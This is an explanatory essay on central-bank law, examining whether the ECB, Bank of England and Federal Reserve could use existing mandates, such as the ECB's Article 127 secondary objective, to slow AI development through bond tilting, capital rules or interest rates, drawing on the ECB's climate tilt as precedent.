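# Secondary Objectives and Government Remit Letters: Can Central Banks Use Existing Law to Slow AI?

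## What gives a central bank the legal power to pursue a goal?

A central bank is a public body that manages the money of a country or a group of countries. It sets the interest rate that anchors other rates in the economy, lends to commercial banks and, in many places, supervises them. Politicians write its founding law and appoint its leaders, but they usually keep out of its decisions on interest rates, because a government facing an election has a motive to keep borrowing cheap. Voters therefore have little direct control over a central bank. The main check on it is its founding law, which defines its purpose and powers, and courts can strike down a decision that exceeds them.

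The European Central Bank (ECB), which runs monetary policy for the euro area, draws its powers from the EU treaties, above all Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The Bank of England draws its powers from Acts of Parliament, and the UK Treasury, the finance ministry, sends the Bank's committees remit letters that specify the government's economic policy, make recommendations, or both. The US Federal Reserve (Fed) works under statutes passed by Congress. All three exist mainly to keep prices and the financial system stable. The European and British texts add a secondary objective of supporting wider economic policy, which the bank must pursue only where doing so does not harm its primary objective. If a government adopted a policy of slowing the development of artificial intelligence, whether the central bank could help without a new law would depend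 on what authority a stated goal carries.

### Objective, power, instrument, duty

Arguments about central banks often confuse four things. An objective is the bank's purpose. A task, or power, is what the bank may do. An instrument is the tool it uses to do it. A duty to have regard requires the bank to consider a matter and be able to show that it did, but not to achieve a particular result.

The May 2026 edition of the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* opens with a list of the Fed's functions. The first joins a power, conducting monetary policy, to an objective, promoting maximum employment and stable prices. It does not name the instrument, which in practice is chiefly the Fed's policy interest rate. In Europe, the distinction between objectives, tasks and instruments has legal force. *The mandate of the ECB* (Ioannidis, Hlásková Murphy and Zilioli, 2021) treats them as separate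 limits, and an ECB measure has to fall within all three. The paper, written by three ECB lawyers for the bank's strategy review, does not bind the bank, but it sets out in detail how the bank's own lawyers read the Treaties.

Article 11 TFEU, which requires the EU to integrate environmental protection into all its policies, is an example of a duty to have regard. Ioannidis and colleagues read it as an obligation to take the environment into account when carrying out existing tasks, rather than to achieve particular results. The duty has some legal force, because someone could challenge an ECB measure if the bank could not show how it had weighed environmental protection. But it creates no new powers, so a central bank that must consider the environment when it buys bonds still needs a separate legal basis for buying them.

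### Why a goal alone confers no power

An objective governs how a central bank uses its existing powers and does not give it new ones. The ECB's primary objective is price stability, for example, and a cap on supermarket prices might well serve that objective for a while. But the ECB cannot impose a cap, because the Treaties give it no authority over shop prices.

Under the principle of conferral, an EU institution may act only within the powers that the member states gave it in the Treaties, and the member states keep all other powers. This rule constrains the secondary objective most. Article 127 requires the ECB to support the general economic policies in the Union, and Ioannidis and colleagues rely heavily on the word "support" to argue that the ECB may support policies that other institutions have made but may not make its own. Their example is social justice, which is among the Union's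 aims. To support social justice in the abstract, the ECB would have to decide for itself what the phrase means, and would therefore be making policy. They allow that the answer could change if the responsible institutions had already laid down precise criteria. The ECB also has no separate tools for the secondary objective and must use the ones it holds for its monetary functions.

A central bank's legal powers are also limited to certain purposes. The EU's Court of Justice considers both the objective and the instrument when it decides whether an ECB measure counts as monetary policy. A central bank can therefore act unlawfully by using an ordinary tool for a goal outside its mandate.

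American law reaches a similar result through different rules. In *The Federal Reserve's Mandates*, Zaring and Zhang (2023) asked whether the Fed could take on goals such as protecting the climate without going back to Congress, and found several legal obstacles. Two of them, the major questions doctrine and the nondelegation doctrine, essentially require that Congress clearly grant a power before an agency uses it to make policy.

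A decision outside a public body's powers is unlawful, even if it is wise and popular. English lawyers call such a decision *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"), and a court can quash it. The Court of Justice can annul an act of the ECB, and US courts can set aside a Fed decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make rules and decisions. In practice, judges are deferential. Zaring and Zhang note that the Fed rarely faces lawsuits and that courts have shown financial regulators "super-deference", while the Court of Justice overturns the ECB's economic assessments only for manifest error. But this deference mostly concerns forecasts and technical choices. A central bank could probably expect less of it when trying to hold back a particular industry, and Zaring and Zhang think that unfamiliar goals would raise the Fed's risk of litigation.

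### Why the question arises for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Developers train and run them in data centres full of specialised chips. For years, the large technology companies that build the most data centres, known as hyperscalers, had enough cash coming in to limit their borrowing. That changed in 2026, according to the Fed findings in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

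Citing the Fed's November stability report, Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that debt issuance tied to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Its share of all new investment-grade debt (debt that rating agencies consider fairly safe) from non-financial companies rose from under 6% to about 31%. Seven technology companies had also made more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debt. Over $1 trillion of this is leases that have yet to start. The rest is guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. The Fed cautions that these figures are undiscounted and not directly comparable with debt.

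Estimates of AI-related borrowing vary widely depending on what is counted. In Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England puts this year's AI-related bonds at just over $305 billion, or around 8% of investment-grade corporate issuance. The Fed's figure is 31%, but the Bank counted only the hyperscalers and left out chipmakers and data-centre operators. Dina (2026), in *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe*, reported in July that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had doubled their debt and were crowding into European bond markets. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) includes a separate analysis of big tech's euro bonds.

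A company has little reason to care how a central bank judges its bonds unless it borrows to pay for its data centres instead of using profits. Central banks influence the cost of borrowing more than anything else.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Most measures like these would need new law, which takes time and may never pass, so existing powers are worth examining even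 though nobody wrote them with AI in mind.

### Four measures that could slow AI

An AI-slowing measure is a financial measure whose purpose is to slow frontier AI development. Central banks have four tools that could plausibly serve that purpose.

One option is tilting, which means favouring some issuers' bonds over others' to serve a policy goal. Central banks can do this when they buy corporate bonds to bring down long-term interest rates. They can also do it when they lend to commercial banks against collateral, which is assets the borrower pledges and the central bank can sell if the loan goes unpaid. A central bank that tilted against AI developers and data-centre owners would buy fewer of their bonds, or lend less against each one. Investors would then want those bonds a little less, so the companies would have to offer a higher interest rate. The size of the effect depends on whether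 the central bank is still buying corporate bonds. Once it stops, it can tilt only its existing holdings and its collateral terms.

A second candidate is a higher capital requirement, which is the amount of shareholders' money that a bank must hold against its loans. The requirement rises with the risk weight, a percentage that reflects how risky the rules take a type of loan to be:

required capital = loan × risk weight × minimum capital ratio

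A bank that lends £100 million to a data-centre developer, with a risk weight of 100% and a minimum capital ratio of 10%, needs £10 million of capital. If the regulator raises the risk weight to 150%, the bank needs £15 million. If shareholders expect a return of 12% a year and the bank could otherwise have borrowed the extra £5 million at 4%, the change costs the bank £400,000 a year. It would have to charge about 0.4 percentage points more on the loan to break even. That would hurt a developer with thin margins but have little effect on a company that expects enormous returns from AI.

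Capital requirements for banks also don't cover much of the financing for data centres. Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier slices of data-centre debt. The largest US banking groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure, but this figure includes exposure to utilities, private credit vehicles and large technology firms generally, so it overstates their lending for AI.

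Supervisory pressure is less visible because supervisors talk to banks constantly and mostly in private. Without writing a rule, they can question a bank's lending to one industry or criticise how it manages the risk, and a bank that wants to stay on good terms with its supervisor may lend less. Acting informally is quick, but it is also legally weaker. Zaring and Zhang warn that if the Fed in effect makes law through guidance or private communication, it may breach the requirement to act through a formal rule or a decision in an individual case.

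The bluntest of the four is a higher policy interest rate, the rate that the central bank sets on its own dealings with commercial banks. A higher rate makes credit more expensive for households and businesses, which slows spending and hiring. It would affect data centres even where the lender is a private fund that no bank supervisor oversees, but it would also affect all other borrowers, including homeowners and small businesses. Major central banks were already raising rates in 2026, which the ECB links to inflation from higher energy prices. Those increases may well hold back some data-centre building, but they are not measures to slow AI, because their purpose is to bring inflation down and courts distinguish a measure's purpose from its side effects.

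### A four-part test

Whether a central bank could lawfully adopt any of these measures turns on four questions, and the measure has to get past every one.

1. Does the text name a goal that the measure serves? No central bank's founding law mentions slowing AI, so the goal would have to fit under some broader phrase, such as the government's economic policy. A duty to have regard is not enough, because it requires only that the bank consider the matter.

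2. Who decides what that goal means? A broad phrase is of little use to a central bank that has no authority to fill it in. On the reading of Ioannidis and colleagues, the ECB has to look to policies that the EU's political institutions have already shaped. In Britain much depends on what the Treasury puts in its letters, and in the United States on what Congress has enacted.

3. Does the body hold a suitable instrument? This is partly a legal question and partly a practical one, since a tool may be lawful and still fail to reach the companies concerned. Some tools are also busy already. Zaring and Zhang cite the economist Jan Tinbergen's principle that a government with several targets needs several instruments, and a single interest rate can suit both inflation and AI policy only by luck.

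4. What limit overrides it? The primary objective comes first. Behind it stand general rules of law, among them proportionality, under which a measure must be suited to its aim and go no further than necessary, and equal treatment, which matters as soon as a bank treats some issuers worse than others. Ioannidis and colleagues think the ECB might have to justify itself more fully when it relies on the secondary objective.

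To take an example unrelated to AI, suppose a government wants fewer people to buy second homes, and its central bank has a secondary objective of supporting the government's economic policy. Housing plausibly counts as economic policy, so the legal text covers the goal. Ministers have published a target, so the central bank is not inventing the policy. It can raise the risk weight on second-home mortgages, which would affect the right loans. But if the law forbids it to set risk weights for any reason except keeping banks sound, and these mortgages are no riskier than others, the measure fails on the fourth question even though it passes the first three.

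## What does Article 127 require and allow the European Central Bank to do?

Article 127 opens the Treaty's chapter on monetary policy. Its first paragraph makes price stability the primary objective of the European System of Central Banks, which consists of the ECB and the national central banks. As a secondary objective, the system "shall support the general economic policies in the Union", provided that it does so "without prejudice to the objective of price stability". This support is meant to contribute to the Union's aims, which Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) lists. The system must also respect the principle of an open market economy with free competition. Lawyers usually refer to the ECB alone because it governs the system.

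The member states agreed the core of Article 127 in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 and have changed little since. Only a treaty amendment could change the text, so what the ECB must and may do depends almost entirely on how it is interpreted. The most detailed interpretation from inside the ECB is a 2021 paper by Ioannidis and two other ECB lawyers. Academic lawyers have since disputed parts of it.

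### "Without prejudice": price stability comes first

The words "without prejudice" rank price stability above the ECB's secondary objective. The ECB may not weigh the two evenly, for example by accepting a little more inflation in return for a lot more employment. Ioannidis and colleagues derive a tie-break rule from this ranking. The ECB must choose the option that is better for price stability, and if two options serve price stability equally well, it must choose the one that better supports the general economic policies in the Union.

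Suppose inflation is 1.4%, below the ECB's target of 2%, and interest rates are already about as low as they can usefully go. The ECB therefore decides to buy €20 billion of bonds a month. Suppose also that the EU has adopted a policy of getting more credit to small companies. ECB staff compare two options:

- Option A is to buy only the bonds of large companies.
- Option B is to spend the same total, but to put €5 billion of it into securities backed by loans to small companies.

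If staff forecast that either option would bring inflation back to 2% within two years, at similar cost and risk, the ECB has to choose B, even if A is simpler to explain or more familiar.

Now suppose that few investors trade the small-company securities, so buying them does less to lower overall interest rates. Option B would then bring inflation only to 1.7% in the same two years. The ECB must choose A, even if B would help thousands of small companies, because it may not weigh that benefit against a worse result on inflation. The ECB could bring inflation to 2% under B by raising its purchases to, say, €23 billion a month. But it would then take on more bonds and more risk, and the rule applies only if all other relevant factors are equal.

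Real forecasts are much less exact than these. A difference of 0.1 percentage points in a two-year inflation forecast means very little, so much depends on how close two forecasts must be for the Governing Council, the ECB's main decision-making body, to treat them as equal. Ioannidis and colleagues say that when the effects are uncertain, the Council should prefer the measure less likely to harm price stability. They also mention an argument that the secondary objective could carry more weight once inflation is on target, because the ECB then only has to keep it there.

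The ECB has adopted the tie-break rule. *How the ECB can stay in a 'good place'* (Grünewald, Schoenmaker and Kramer, 2025), an analysis for the European Parliament, quotes the bank's annual report for 2023, which explains that the Governing Council chooses the set of instruments that best supports policies on growth, employment and social inclusion, provided that the alternatives are "equally conducive and not prejudicial to price stability". The analysis contrasts this with the Reserve Bank of Australia, which has to pursue both low inflation and low unemployment and so can balance its objectives more evenly than the ECB can. Its governor, Michele Bullock, explained in 2023 that raising interest rates more sharply might have brought inflation down sooner, but that the board had judged the harm to households, businesses and jobs to be too great.

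The ECB has some freedom over timing. In its current strategy statement, the ECB (2025) aims for 2% inflation "over the medium term", without a fixed deadline. As long as the public still expects inflation to return to 2%, the Governing Council may take account of other considerations relevant to price stability when it decides how fast to get there. A somewhat slower return therefore does not automatically breach the primary objective.

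### Which policies must the ECB support?

The word "shall" makes support an obligation. Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, has called the secondary objective "a duty, not an option" (reported in van 't Klooster and de Boer, 2022, *What to Do with the ECB's Secondary Mandate*). Ioannidis and colleagues also read the duty as meaning that the ECB should not support an economic policy that conflicts with the Union's objectives. At a minimum, it should check that its own monetary policy does not undermine policies that promote those objectives.

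The phrase "general economic policies" can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, it covers only policies that aim at balanced economic growth. The argument for this reading is that the Treaty deals with employment, social policy and the environment under separate titles, which would hardly be necessary if they were already part of economic policy. On the broad reading, the phrase covers every EU or national policy with a general economic dimension, including taxes, spending and regulation, especially the rules of the EU's internal market.

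On the narrow reading, an EU programme to bring young people into work, for example, would fall outside the ECB's duty, because employment has a separate title in the treaty. On the broad reading, it would probably count. Ioannidis and colleagues do not formally choose between the two readings, but they find explicit support for the broad one in Article 120 TFEU, which requires member states to conduct their *economic* policies so as to contribute to the objectives in Article 3 TEU. Those objectives include social progress and environmental protection. If economic policy has to serve them, it can hardly be only about growth.

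Whichever reading is right, the policy also has to be "general". Ioannidis and colleagues take this to exclude policies that are specialised in their subject matter or application, such as those for individual member states or specialised industry sectors. A plan to save one country's shipyards would be excluded on both grounds. They do not say exactly how specialised a policy must be to be excluded. Presumably the policy's scope matters, not how evenly its effects fall, since most broad policies affect some industries much more than others. A carbon price, for example, costs a cement maker far more than a law firm, but it is not specific to cement. A measure written for one industry would be harder to call general, unless it were part of a wider policy.

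The ECB must support economic policies "in the Union", rather than "of the Union". The EU has exclusive control over monetary policy for the euro area, but member states set their own economic policies and only coordinate them, so there is no single EU economic policy for the ECB to support. Van 't Klooster and de Boer conclude that the ECB has to work out a general direction from EU-wide policies and those of the different member states. This gives the ECB a lot of leeway, but no obvious answer when large member states want opposite things.

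### Supporting policies without making them

Article 3 TEU sets out a long list of aims, including balanced economic growth, price stability, a competitive social market economy aiming at full employment and social progress, a high level of environmental protection, and scientific and technological advance. These aims can easily conflict, and they are so general that, as van 't Klooster and de Boer point out, it is hard to imagine a policy that would not contribute to at least one. If the ECB could act on the list directly, it could justify almost any policy.

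Under the wording of Article 127, the ECB can contribute to the broader objectives only by supporting policies that serve them. To do something for employment, for example, it has to find an employment policy that the responsible institutions have already shaped. Ioannidis and colleagues advise the ECB to identify the policy it is supporting when it describes such a measure, and to avoid suggesting that it pursues the broader objective directly.

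This reading rests on institutional balance as well as conferral. Institutional balance requires each EU institution to exercise its powers with due regard for those of the others. The Council, in which national ministers meet, and the European Parliament together make most EU law. If the ECB could set its own employment or environmental policy and call it support, it would take over responsibilities that the Treaties give to the Council and Parliament.

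Monetary policy may still affect the rest of the economy, which it cannot avoid doing. In *Weiss*, its 2018 judgment on the ECB's purchases of government bonds, the Court of Justice accepted that the bank must affect the real economy to influence inflation, and that it may do so knowingly. The Court also held that the drafters of the Treaties did not intend to separate economic and monetary policy absolutely. The limits on support matter when the ECB goes further and aims at an economic policy goal.

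Kreuzhuber (2025), in *Legal considerations regarding the European Central Bank's (new) monetary policy strategy*, agrees that the ECB has only a supporting role and describes this as the prevailing opinion among lawyers. She adds that the ECB may not rank the objectives in Article 3 either. In her view, whoever is responsible for each policy field interprets and ranks the objectives as part of that work. For example, Parliament and the Council make environmental policy, and the member states coordinate their employment policies with the EU. She does not say who should rank the objectives across fields.

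In practice the ECB does select among the EU's objectives. Its 2025 strategy statement mentions growth, a competitive social market economy, full employment, social progress and the environment, but not scientific and technological advance. Van 't Klooster and de Boer had criticised the same omission in the 2021 version, arguing that technological progress clearly depends on the cost of finance. The statement introduces its list with "include", so the omission probably has no legal effect. But it does show how easily a central bank can start setting priorities rather than supporting them.

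### Five criteria for choosing among policies

The ECB cannot support every policy at once. Ioannidis and colleagues think that it has discretion over which policies to support first, as long as it can justify its choice. They derive five criteria from the Treaties:

1. **Political priority.** The ECB should follow the priorities of the European Council (the heads of state or government), the Council and Parliament. Those of the European Commission, the EU's executive, may matter too. The institutions express their priorities mainly by passing laws and entering into international agreements, but also by other means, such as the broad economic guidelines that the Council adopts under Article 121(2) TFEU.
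2. **Closeness to price stability.** The ECB could favour policies that lie near its primary objective and its own expertise, and must exclude any that would endanger price stability.
3. **Precision.** A precise and unconditional policy leaves the ECB little to decide for itself, so backing it comes closest to mere support.
4. **Importance for the Union's objectives.** A policy on which all the other objectives depend has a stronger claim than one that serves a single objective.
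5. **The horizontal provisions.** These are Treaty articles that apply to everything the EU does, such as those on gender equality, employment, health and the environment. They can strengthen the case for supporting a policy that serves the same end.

The paper does not rank the criteria, and it leaves the final choice to the Governing Council, which may also develop others. Political priority and precision fit the idea of support best, because both reduce how much the ECB has to decide. The fourth criterion is more awkward because the ECB would have to judge which policies matter most to the Union, and the rest of the paper mostly argues that others should make that judgment.

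In the bond-buying example, the small-company policy would do well if EU legislators had defined which companies count as small and made their access to credit a stated priority, but badly if it consisted only of a few speeches about the importance of entrepreneurs.

### The open-market principle

The last sentence of Article 127(1) limits how the ECB may pursue its primary and secondary objectives. The ECB should not unduly disrupt markets or restrict competition, because the Treaty assumes that markets are generally the main way to allocate resources efficiently. According to Ioannidis and colleagues, the ECB may still interfere with a market if either objective requires it and the interference is proportionate.

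For years the ECB tried to meet this requirement through market neutrality, which meant buying bonds roughly in proportion to what was on the market to disturb relative prices as little as possible. The term does not appear in the Treaties, and Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that the ECB does not have to follow it strictly. They add that the ECB has no general mandate to correct market failures. It cannot disfavor an industry simply because ECB economists think investors have mispriced the industry's bonds.

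The politicians have been less clear. The European Parliament's *European Central Bank* (2026), a resolution adopted in February, invites the ECB to address market failures and, in the same paragraph, to respect market neutrality. The ECB often will not be able to do both. The ECB's *Feedback on the input provided by the European Parliament* (2026) is closer to its lawyers' view. It describes the open-market principle as a framework for proportionate intervention, not a prohibition on influencing markets. It also maintains that the ECB can depart from neutrality where necessary to achieve its objectives or manage its risks.

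Option B in the example raises the same question. It moves €5 billion a month away from the bonds of large companies, which have done nothing to deserve higher borrowing costs. The ECB would need to explain why helping small companies required a shift of that size.

### Can the secondary objective justify a measure on its own?

In the example so far, the ECB was buying bonds to raise inflation, and the secondary objective affected only which bonds it bought. Suppose instead that inflation is at 2% and likely to stay there, so the ECB doesn't need to buy any. Could it still adjust one of its instruments purely to help small companies, if the change didn't harm price stability?

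On a strict view, which Ioannidis and colleagues describe without adopting, the ECB cannot take a measure for the sake of its secondary objective. The argument is that the Treaty requires the ECB to "maintain" price stability, which is a permanent task, so any support for other policies must take place in the course of that task and use instruments that exist for monetary functions. The secondary objective would then only break ties between measures the ECB would take anyway.

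Van 't Klooster and de Boer consider it "most plausible" that the secondary objective can serve as an alternative legal basis. They argue that "shall support" imposes an obligation of its own, and that "without prejudice" sets out which objective prevails. Such a rule implies that the two might conflict, which suggests that the ECB need not always pursue them together. They also point to changes in central banking. When the ECB relied on a single interest rate, it could not sensibly aim at two goals. It now has several instruments, and could adjust one to serve the secondary objective while using the others to control inflation. Van 't Klooster and de Boer think that the ECB may pursue mainly economic aims in this way, and they cite several other legal scholars who agree.

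Even on this generous reading, the measure has to be part of monetary policy. For instance, the ECB could more easily defend offering better collateral terms for small-company loans within its existing lending operations than setting up a new fund to lend to small companies. The fund would look very much like economic policy paid for with central bank money.

Kreuzhuber takes a middle position. She accepts that the secondary objective can be a basis for action when combined with the ECB's task of defining and implementing monetary policy. But in her view, the responsible policymaker must set the direction before the ECB acts, and the measure must not jeopardise price stability. Her position differs from that of Ioannidis and colleagues mostly in emphasis, since they too require an existing policy for the ECB to support.

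The Court of Justice has not tested any of this, as Ioannidis and colleagues acknowledge. When they wrote in 2021, the ECB had never explicitly used the secondary objective as a legal basis. Kreuzhuber notes that it did so in September 2022, when it changed the rules for its corporate bond purchases for climate reasons. That decision is a useful but limited precedent, because the ECB had set up the programme to raise inflation, and its 2026 feedback gives financial risk to its own balance sheet as another reason for the change. A supporter of the strict view could therefore accept the decision as a tie-break within an existing programme. Nobody has yet had to defend a measure that rested on the secondary objective alone.

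### Who should specify the objective?

Van 't Klooster and de Boer argue that the secondary objective puts the ECB in a paradoxical position. The objective is binding, so the ECB has to act on it. But it is also indeterminate, because the Treaties do not specify which policies or aims should come first, and only supportive, so the ECB lacks the authority to fill the gap itself. The ECB therefore breaches its duty if it does nothing, and makes economic policy if it picks its own goals. In *The ECB Cannot Ignore its Secondary Mandate* (2021), a shorter version for the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, they call the ECB's long neglect of the objective illegal. They also say the bank should not take over decisions that belong to governments, such as whether Europe keeps its nuclear power stations.

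They propose coordination, in which the EU's political institutions would specify the objective and the ECB would decide how to act on it. The Council could do this through its broad economic guidelines under Article 121(2), although Parliament has little part in that procedure. Alternatively, Parliament could set out its interpretation in its yearly resolution on the ECB's annual report, then use its quarterly hearings with the ECB's president to ask what the bank had done about it. Either institution could rank the objectives in Article 3 or answer narrower questions, such as how the ECB should take into account the economic side effects of bond purchases. Lawmakers could also state in a new financial law that they consider it relevant to monetary policy.

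The idea has a partial precedent. In 2012, during the euro crisis, the ECB announced that it might buy the government bonds of countries in trouble, but only if they had agreed to conditions set under the euro area's rescue funds. Under its previous bond-buying programme, the ECB had informally set conditions on its own authority. Van 't Klooster and de Boer see the 2012 arrangement as an example of the ECB building a decision by politicians into the design of its operations.

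The obvious objection is that Article 130 TFEU protects the ECB's independence. The ECB may not seek instructions from governments or other EU institutions, and those bodies may not try to influence its decision-makers in the performance of their tasks. Kreuzhuber finds guidance from Parliament on the secondary objective "problematic" because it may amount to such influence. She also doubts that the Council could achieve much, since its guidelines are only recommendations.

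Van 't Klooster and de Boer reply that the Treaties already allow other institutions considerable contact with the ECB. The president of the Council may attend meetings of the Governing Council and submit motions for it to discuss, and Parliament may question the ECB's president. They also cite a 2002 advisory opinion to the Court of Justice by Advocate General Francis Jacobs. In his view, the Treaty prohibits only influence that could undermine the ECB's ability to carry out its tasks with a view to price stability. Guidance on the secondary objective would not bind the ECB and could not displace price stability as its primary objective.

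This is a reasonable answer to the legal objection, but the more freedom the ECB has to disregard the guidance, the less the guidance settles what the objective means. If the Council and Parliament issued conflicting priorities, the ECB would again have to choose between them. A binding specification would solve that problem, but van 't Klooster and de Boer accept that it would violate Article 130.

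The case for coordination is partly democratic, and this part has also been criticised. Grünewald and van 't Klooster (2023), in *New strategy, new accountability?*, argue that since 2008 the ECB has moved far beyond the narrow role envisaged in the Maastricht Treaty, but still keeps to the Treaty's few provisions on accountability. Van der Sluis (2025), in *Who needs accountability?*, responds that national parliaments understood what they were approving when they accepted the Treaty, so the ECB's low level of accountability is itself the result of a democratic decision, and calls to strengthen it in the name of democracy are paternalistic. If this is right, it weakens the claim that democracy requires coordination, but not the argument that the Treaties permit it.

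The academic proposal has had some influence. According to Positive Money Europe, a campaign group that helped promote the proposal, an earlier parliamentary resolution suggested using the text "to provide input to the ECB on secondary objectives". Van 't Klooster's later *Overcoming myopia in the ECB's 2025 monetary policy strategy review* (2025) goes further and recommends coordinating monetary policy with fiscal, industrial and competition policy as part of a wider EU system for managing inflation.

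But a parliament may also use its guidance to narrow the objective. In its February 2026 resolution, the European Parliament acknowledges in a section on the secondary objective that the ECB must support the general economic policies, but then says it should consider the effects of climate change only "from a price stability perspective". The secondary objective would then add almost nothing in climate policy, where the ECB has used it most. The climate laws that Parliament helped to pass remain in force, so the priorities in its legislation differ from those in its resolution. The first criterion of Ioannidis and colleagues favours the legislation, because they treat legal acts as the main way the institutions express priorities. In its reply to the resolution, the ECB still listed support for the EU's climate goals among its reasons for having tilted its bond purchases.

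## How has the European Central Bank used its secondary objective?

For its first two decades, the ECB barely mentioned the secondary objective. Van 't Klooster and de Boer searched more than 2,500 speeches that members of the Governing Council gave between 1997 and 2020. They found "primary objective" in 441 speeches but an explicit reference to a secondary objective in only 10, half of which date from 1998 and 1999. The ECB's strategies of 1998 and 2003 defined price stability with a number but did not define the secondary objective.

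### The note of January 2002

The Governing Council had debated the secondary objective heavily in its early years, so van 't Klooster and de Boer made two document requests to find out what it had concluded. The ECB said that, apart from background papers, it had only a seven-page note from January 2002. In that note, the economics department, then led by Otmar Issing, argued that the ECB has no objective other than price stability.

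Its argument first reduces the Union's long list of aims to growth and employment. It then relies on the theory that money is neutral in the long run. A central bank can briefly push the economy beyond its capacity, but people come to expect higher inflation, and the country ends up with higher prices and no more jobs than before. On this view, stable prices are the best thing a central bank can offer workers and businesses, so the ECB automatically meets its secondary objective by meeting its primary one.

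The note adds that the Treaty never uses the term "secondary objectives". This is true but proves little, because calling price stability the "primary" objective implies that there are others. The economic argument is stronger, but it concerns how high interest rates should be, not whose bonds a central bank should buy. The choice of bonds hardly mattered in 2002, because the ECB started buying corporate bonds only in 2016.

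The ECB justified its actions by price stability even when much more was at stake. The euro might not have survived without the ECB's 2012 offer to buy government bonds, but the bank still defended the offer by arguing that it could not control inflation without stable bond markets.

### The turn to climate

The ECB's approach changed with the strategy review that ended in July 2021. In its new strategy statement, the ECB named several of the Union's objectives, including a high level of environmental protection, and it published a climate action plan alongside the statement. But its accompanying overview discusses climate change under considerations "relevant to the pursuit of price stability". The ECB therefore had two legal reasons to act on climate from the start, its secondary objective and price stability, and did not have to choose between them.

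In April 2021 the environmental law charity ClientEarth sued the National Bank of Belgium, one of the national central banks that buy corporate bonds on the ECB's behalf. ClientEarth argued that the purchases ignored the environmental duty in Article 11 TFEU, and it wanted the Brussels court to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The court dismissed the case that December on procedural grounds. ClientEarth appealed but dropped the case after the ECB announced that it would make its bond purchases greener, so no court ruled on whether the original purchases were lawful.

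In July 2022, the ECB (2022) announced a package of climate measures for its bond holdings, collateral rules and risk management, the most prominent of which was tilting.

### How the tilt worked

The ECB was no longer adding to its corporate bonds in 2022, but when a bond matured it still spent the proceeds on new ones. From October it tilted these reinvestments towards companies with better climate scores. The ECB (2022) built each company's score from three parts:

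- its past emissions, compared both with its own sector and with all eligible companies
- how ambitious its targets for cutting emissions were
- the quality of its emissions reporting

The score changed the company's weight in the benchmark that guided purchases. Suppose two companies each made up 1% of the benchmark and the ECB was reinvesting €3 billion a month. Without a tilt, it would buy €30 million of each company's bonds. If the scores moved the weights to 1.2% and 0.8%, it would buy €36 million of one and €24 million of the other. (These weights are invented because the ECB did not publish company scores.) The ECB also bid more favourably for new bonds from high scorers and limited the maturity of the bonds it would buy from low scorers. No company lost its eligibility, and monetary policy alone still determined the total amount of purchases.

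The tilt affected a small part of what the ECB owned. Its first climate report covered €395 billion of corporate assets. The next, *Climate-related financial disclosures of Eurosystem assets held for monetary policy purposes* (2024), added government and covered bonds and covered almost €4.5 trillion. Even among corporate bonds, the tilt applied only to reinvestments. The Dutch bank ING expected these to be €2–4 billion a month from January 2023. At that pace, the ECB would need about a year to replace a tenth of its corporate bonds.

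The tilt lasted less than a year in the ECB's main programme. In March 2023 the ECB cut its reinvestments to fight inflation and strengthened the tilt on those that remained. In July it stopped reinvesting in that programme. It continued to make modest tilted purchases under a smaller pandemic programme until the end of 2024.

### What the tilt achieved

The carbon intensity of the ECB's corporate bond portfolio fell by 38%, from 266 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent per million euros in 2021 to 165 in 2024, according to ESG Today's *ECB Sets Goal to Reduce Emissions of €331 Billion Corporate Bond Portfolio*. Tilting accounted for about 26% of that fall, so on its own it lowered the portfolio's carbon intensity by roughly a tenth. Most of the rest came from companies reducing their own emissions.

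Even a tenth probably overstates what the tilt did for the climate. If the ECB buys fewer bonds from a cement maker and more from a software company, its portfolio looks cleaner even if the cement maker emits as much as before. The ECB intended the tilt to give companies a reason to cut emissions, but the portfolio figures cannot show whether any company cut them because of the tilt.

Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, warned in *Monetary policy tightening and the green transition* (2023) that tilting reinvestments would have less effect as the ECB bought fewer bonds, leaving the portfolio's emissions path largely out of its control. She wanted the ECB to consider reshuffling the bonds it already held towards greener companies. This would have let the tilt continue regardless of monetary policy, but the ECB did not adopt it. Instead, the ECB (2025) set a target of cutting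 the portfolio's emission intensity by 7% a year on average, and said it would assess whether to take remedial action if the portfolio deviated from that path. A year later, the ECB (2026) acknowledged that it could no longer tilt the portfolio, so further reductions would depend on the companies themselves.

Schnabel's speech also shows what "without prejudice" means in practice. Wind farms cost a lot to build and little to run, so they depend heavily on cheap credit. She cited simulations in which doubling the discount rate made offshore wind power nearly 45% more expensive but barely affected gas. The ECB had just raised interest rates by 2.5 percentage points and planned to raise them further. Schnabel argued that persistent inflation would harm the green transition more, and that most climate economists in one poll expected higher rates to affect it only mildly. She may well be right,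 but in 2023 the ECB was slightly favouring greener companies' bonds while its far larger policy of raising rates made credit more expensive for all companies.

### The climate factor in collateral rules

After its bond purchases ended, the ECB could still favour greener companies through its collateral rules. It lends banks less than the market value of the assets they pledge, in case their price falls. This reduction is called a haircut.

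In its 2022 package, the ECB promised to limit the share of high-carbon companies' assets in each bank's collateral before the end of 2024. In early July 2025, Positive Money's *How the updated ECB's monetary policy strategy falls short* (2025) said that the ECB had still taken no concrete steps to green its collateral rules. Later that month the ECB (2025) announced a different measure, the climate factor, which reduces the value of a company's bonds as collateral according to how badly a sudden shift to a low-carbon economy could affect them. The reduction depends on the sector's results in a climate stress test, the company's own exposure and the time left until the bond matures.

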